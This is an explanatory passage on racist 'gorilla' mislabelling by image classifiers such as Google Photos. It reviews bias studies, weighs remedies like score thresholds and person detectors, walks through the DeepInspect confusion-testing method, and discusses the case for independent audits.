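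Hazirbas and colleagues got a much worse result in 2024. On average across the models they tested, 72.9 per cent of results for people with the darkest skin were harmful, compared with 21.6 per cent for people with lighter skin. Primates were the most common harmful labels.

Both figures are so high partly because of how the researchers counted. They added only two labels for humans, "people" and "face", so a model could rank both first and its result would still count as harmful if the other three of its top five guesses were apes. This method does not explain the gap between skin tones, because the same rule applied to everyone.

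The study also found that the errors were concentrated on particular people. For 245 of the 5,566 people, the model gave harmful labels in all their videos. A few users can therefore see the insult repeatedly even when the average error rate per photo is low. This resembles Alciné's experience, since he said the app made the mistake only in photos of him and his friend together.

There is little evidence on newer models. Mithila (2026), whose master's thesis is called *Bias Detection and Rotation-Robustness Mitigation in Vision-Language Models and Generative Image Models*, tested Gemma 3, a Google model that writes free-form descriptions of pictures. When Mithila rotated a portrait of an elderly man with deep wrinkles, Gemma described him as a monkey or gorilla. One picture can't establish an error rate for any group, but it shows that a recent Google model could still make this kind of mistake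 without choosing from a fixed list of labels.

Removing a label from a photo app does not address image generators, which can reproduce the same association in pictures without using a label. *T-HITL Effectively Addresses Problematic Associations in Image Generation* (2024) lists the depiction of Black people as primates among the faults that developers should look for.

No one appears to have published error rates by race for Gemini, the model behind Ask Photos.

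### Other remedies and their costs

Google had alternatives to a permanent block, though all had drawbacks. The most obvious was to train the classifier on more photos of Black people, since former employees blamed the error on a shortage of such photos. *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* (Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues, 2025) provides some evidence that the make-up of training data affects bias in models. The researchers labelled the people in a collection of some 400 million web pictures and counted how often men and women appeared alongside particular words. A simple formula based on those counts predicted 60 to 70 per cent of the gender bias in models trained on the collection. They did not measure animal labels, so the figure for the "gorilla" error could be quite different.

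Training a model on more pictures without choosing them carefully can make its labelling worse. In *On Hate Scaling Laws for Data-Swamps* (2023), Birhane, Prabhu and colleagues compared two models of the same design, one trained on 400 million web pictures and the other on 2 billion. They showed each model 597 standardised portraits and offered it "human being" along with OpenAI's seven non-human and crime labels. The model with more data chose "human being" for 9.4 per cent of the portraits, compared with 18.6 per cent for the other model. It labelled 77.4 per cent of the Black men "criminal", compared with 14 per cent for the other model.

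The extra errors were mostly crime labels rather than ape labels, and the larger collection had also passed through a looser filter, so its size may not have caused them. The choice of labels also matters. OpenAI's CLIP model chose one of the seven offensive labels for about 87 per cent of these portraits, but the figure was roughly 18 per cent in OpenAI's test, which offered 14 ordinary labels.

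Collecting better pictures can also harm the people photographed. In 2019 Google tried to include more people with dark skin in the data for a face-recognition feature on Android phones. Its contractors reportedly targeted homeless people and students for face scans, which Google executives called "very disturbing". Companies can avoid this by paying volunteers properly and getting their consent, but that makes a large collection slower and more expensive to build.

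Raising the score threshold for a label loses less than removing the label. Google raised one after AlgorithmWatch showed in 2020 that Google's labelling service labelled a thermometer in a dark-skinned hand a "gun", but a "tool" when the hand had a light overlay. According to Kayser-Bril, the service now shows "gun" only when its confidence score is very high. A higher threshold for gorillas would keep the clearest pictures searchable and lose the blurred or distant ones.

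A threshold works only if the classifier gives lower confidence scores when it is wrong, which was true of BLIP-2 but less so of the larger CLIP models. A threshold also leaves the model's underlying associations in place. When Agarwal and colleagues tested CLIP on photos of members of Congress, a threshold of 4 per cent produced labels such as "lawmaker" for both men and women. At 0.5 per cent, "nanny" and "housekeeper" appeared for women, and "prisoner" and "mobster" for men.

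Google could instead hide the label only when a person may be in the picture. This would keep most photos of gorillas searchable, but not those that also show visitors or keepers. Its success depends on whether the person detector fails on the same photos as the classifier. Suppose the app would otherwise make 3,000 insulting errors a day and the detector misses 1 per cent of people. If its misses are unrelated to the classifier's mistakes, 30 errors a day would remain, but if it misses half of the people whom the classifier mislabels, 1,500 would remain.

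Google's first fix in 2015 may have failed for this reason, and HP sold face-tracking webcams that could not detect some people with dark skin. Detectors have since improved. Girrbach and colleagues used one that looks for whole bodies, not just faces, and found that it worked about equally well for different racial groups. In a check of 200 pictures, it missed at least one person in 7.5 per cent of them and marked something non-human as a person in 10 per cent. In a photo app, missing a person could let an insulting label through, and detecting a person who isn't there could hide a correct gorilla label.

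### Testing for confused labels before release

Google could also look for dangerous confusions before users find them. Ordóñez Román helped to develop a way of doing this, called DeepInspect. Tian, Zhong and colleagues (2019), in *Testing DNN Image Classifiers for Confusion & Bias Errors*, give the "gorilla" tag as their first example of the problem. (A DNN is a deep neural network.) The method works as follows:

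1. The tester runs a large set of photos through the trained network and groups them by the label it predicts. Nobody has to label the photos by hand.
2. For each photo, the tester records which neurons, the network's small computing units, give an output above 0.5. These count as active.
3. For each label, the tester calculates how often each neuron was active. If a neuron was active for 90 of the 100 photos that the network labelled "cow", its value for "cow" is 0.9. Each label ends up with a list of values, one per neuron.
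4. The tester measures the distance between the lists for every pair of labels, by squaring the difference for each neuron, adding up the squares and taking the square root.
5. The tester flags the pairs that are unusually close, meaning more than one standard deviation below the average distance. The network probably has trouble telling these labels apart.

An invented network with three neurons has the values (0.9, 0.2, 0.7) for "gorilla", (0.8, 0.3, 0.6) for "person" and (0.1, 0.9, 0.2) for "kangaroo". The distance from "gorilla" to "person" is √(0.01 + 0.01 + 0.01), or about 0.17, while the distance to "kangaroo" is about 1.17. A tester would want to look at "gorilla" and "person" before releasing this classifier.

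Tian and colleagues checked DeepInspect by comparing its warnings with the mistakes that networks made. On COCO, a collection of everyday scenes with 80 kinds of object, the network often confused 178 of the 3,160 possible pairs. DeepInspect found 138 of these but also flagged 256 other pairs. When the researchers considered only the closest 1 per cent of pairs, all 31 were real confusions.

The method did much worse on ImageNet, which has 1,000 labels. It flagged about 74,000 pairs, and only about 5 per cent were real confusions. Google's 2013 photo search had 1,100 labels, so ImageNet is probably the fairer comparison. But Google could start with the pairs whose confusion would insult someone, such as "person" and each of the apes, and would not have to investigate every flagged pair.

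This test could still have missed the 2015 error. If most of the test photos of people show white people, the values for "person" will mostly describe them, and "person" may look far from "gorilla". Tian and colleagues also offer a bias score, which compares how far two groups are from a third label. They used it for men and women, but a tester could adapt it to skin tone. If d₁ is the distance from "gorilla" to lighter-skinned people and d₂ the distance to darker-skinned people, the score is |d₁ − d₂|/(d₁ + d₂). Distances of 1.0 and 0.5 would give a score of 0.33, and equal distances would give zero. The tester would need plenty of photos of both groups, which Google apparently lacked in 2015.

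### What the two sides still dispute

Google's defenders can reply that the company did more than block words. Its spokesman said it had diversified its image collections, and Ordóñez Román himself guessed that Google might now be able to tell primates from people but that it feared another failure would damage its reputation. In 2023, Google Lens matched a gorilla with pictures of other gorillas. But software can recognise every gorilla and still mistake some people for gorillas, so the Lens test doesn't show that Google has fixed the original error.

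The two sides therefore disagree about an error rate that neither has published. Critics can cite Nest, AlgorithmWatch and the tests of other models, while defenders can cite *DataComp* and work inside Google that outsiders have not seen. This evidence is too weak to settle whether the Photos classifier still makes the mistake at a noticeable rate.

The two sides disagree less about the lost searches. Margaret Mitchell thought people rarely needed to label a gorilla, and The New York Times conceded that consumers might not often search for one. Critics value the label mainly because it would let people see whether the software works. That is a good reason to want a test, but a weaker one for switching the label back on for everyone, since any remaining errors would harm Black users.

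Google could give outsiders that evidence without restoring the label. It could let independent researchers run the classifier on photos from paid volunteers and publish the number of wrong labels for each skin tone. Kayser-Bril argues that nobody can identify the precise causes of such errors without an independent audit, and DeepInspect requires access to the network's internals, which only Google can grant. Google might object that a single published error would lead to more headlines like those of 2015. An audit of 10,000 faces could quickly show that the classifier was still badly broken, but showing that it was safe enough to restore the label would take millions more faces.
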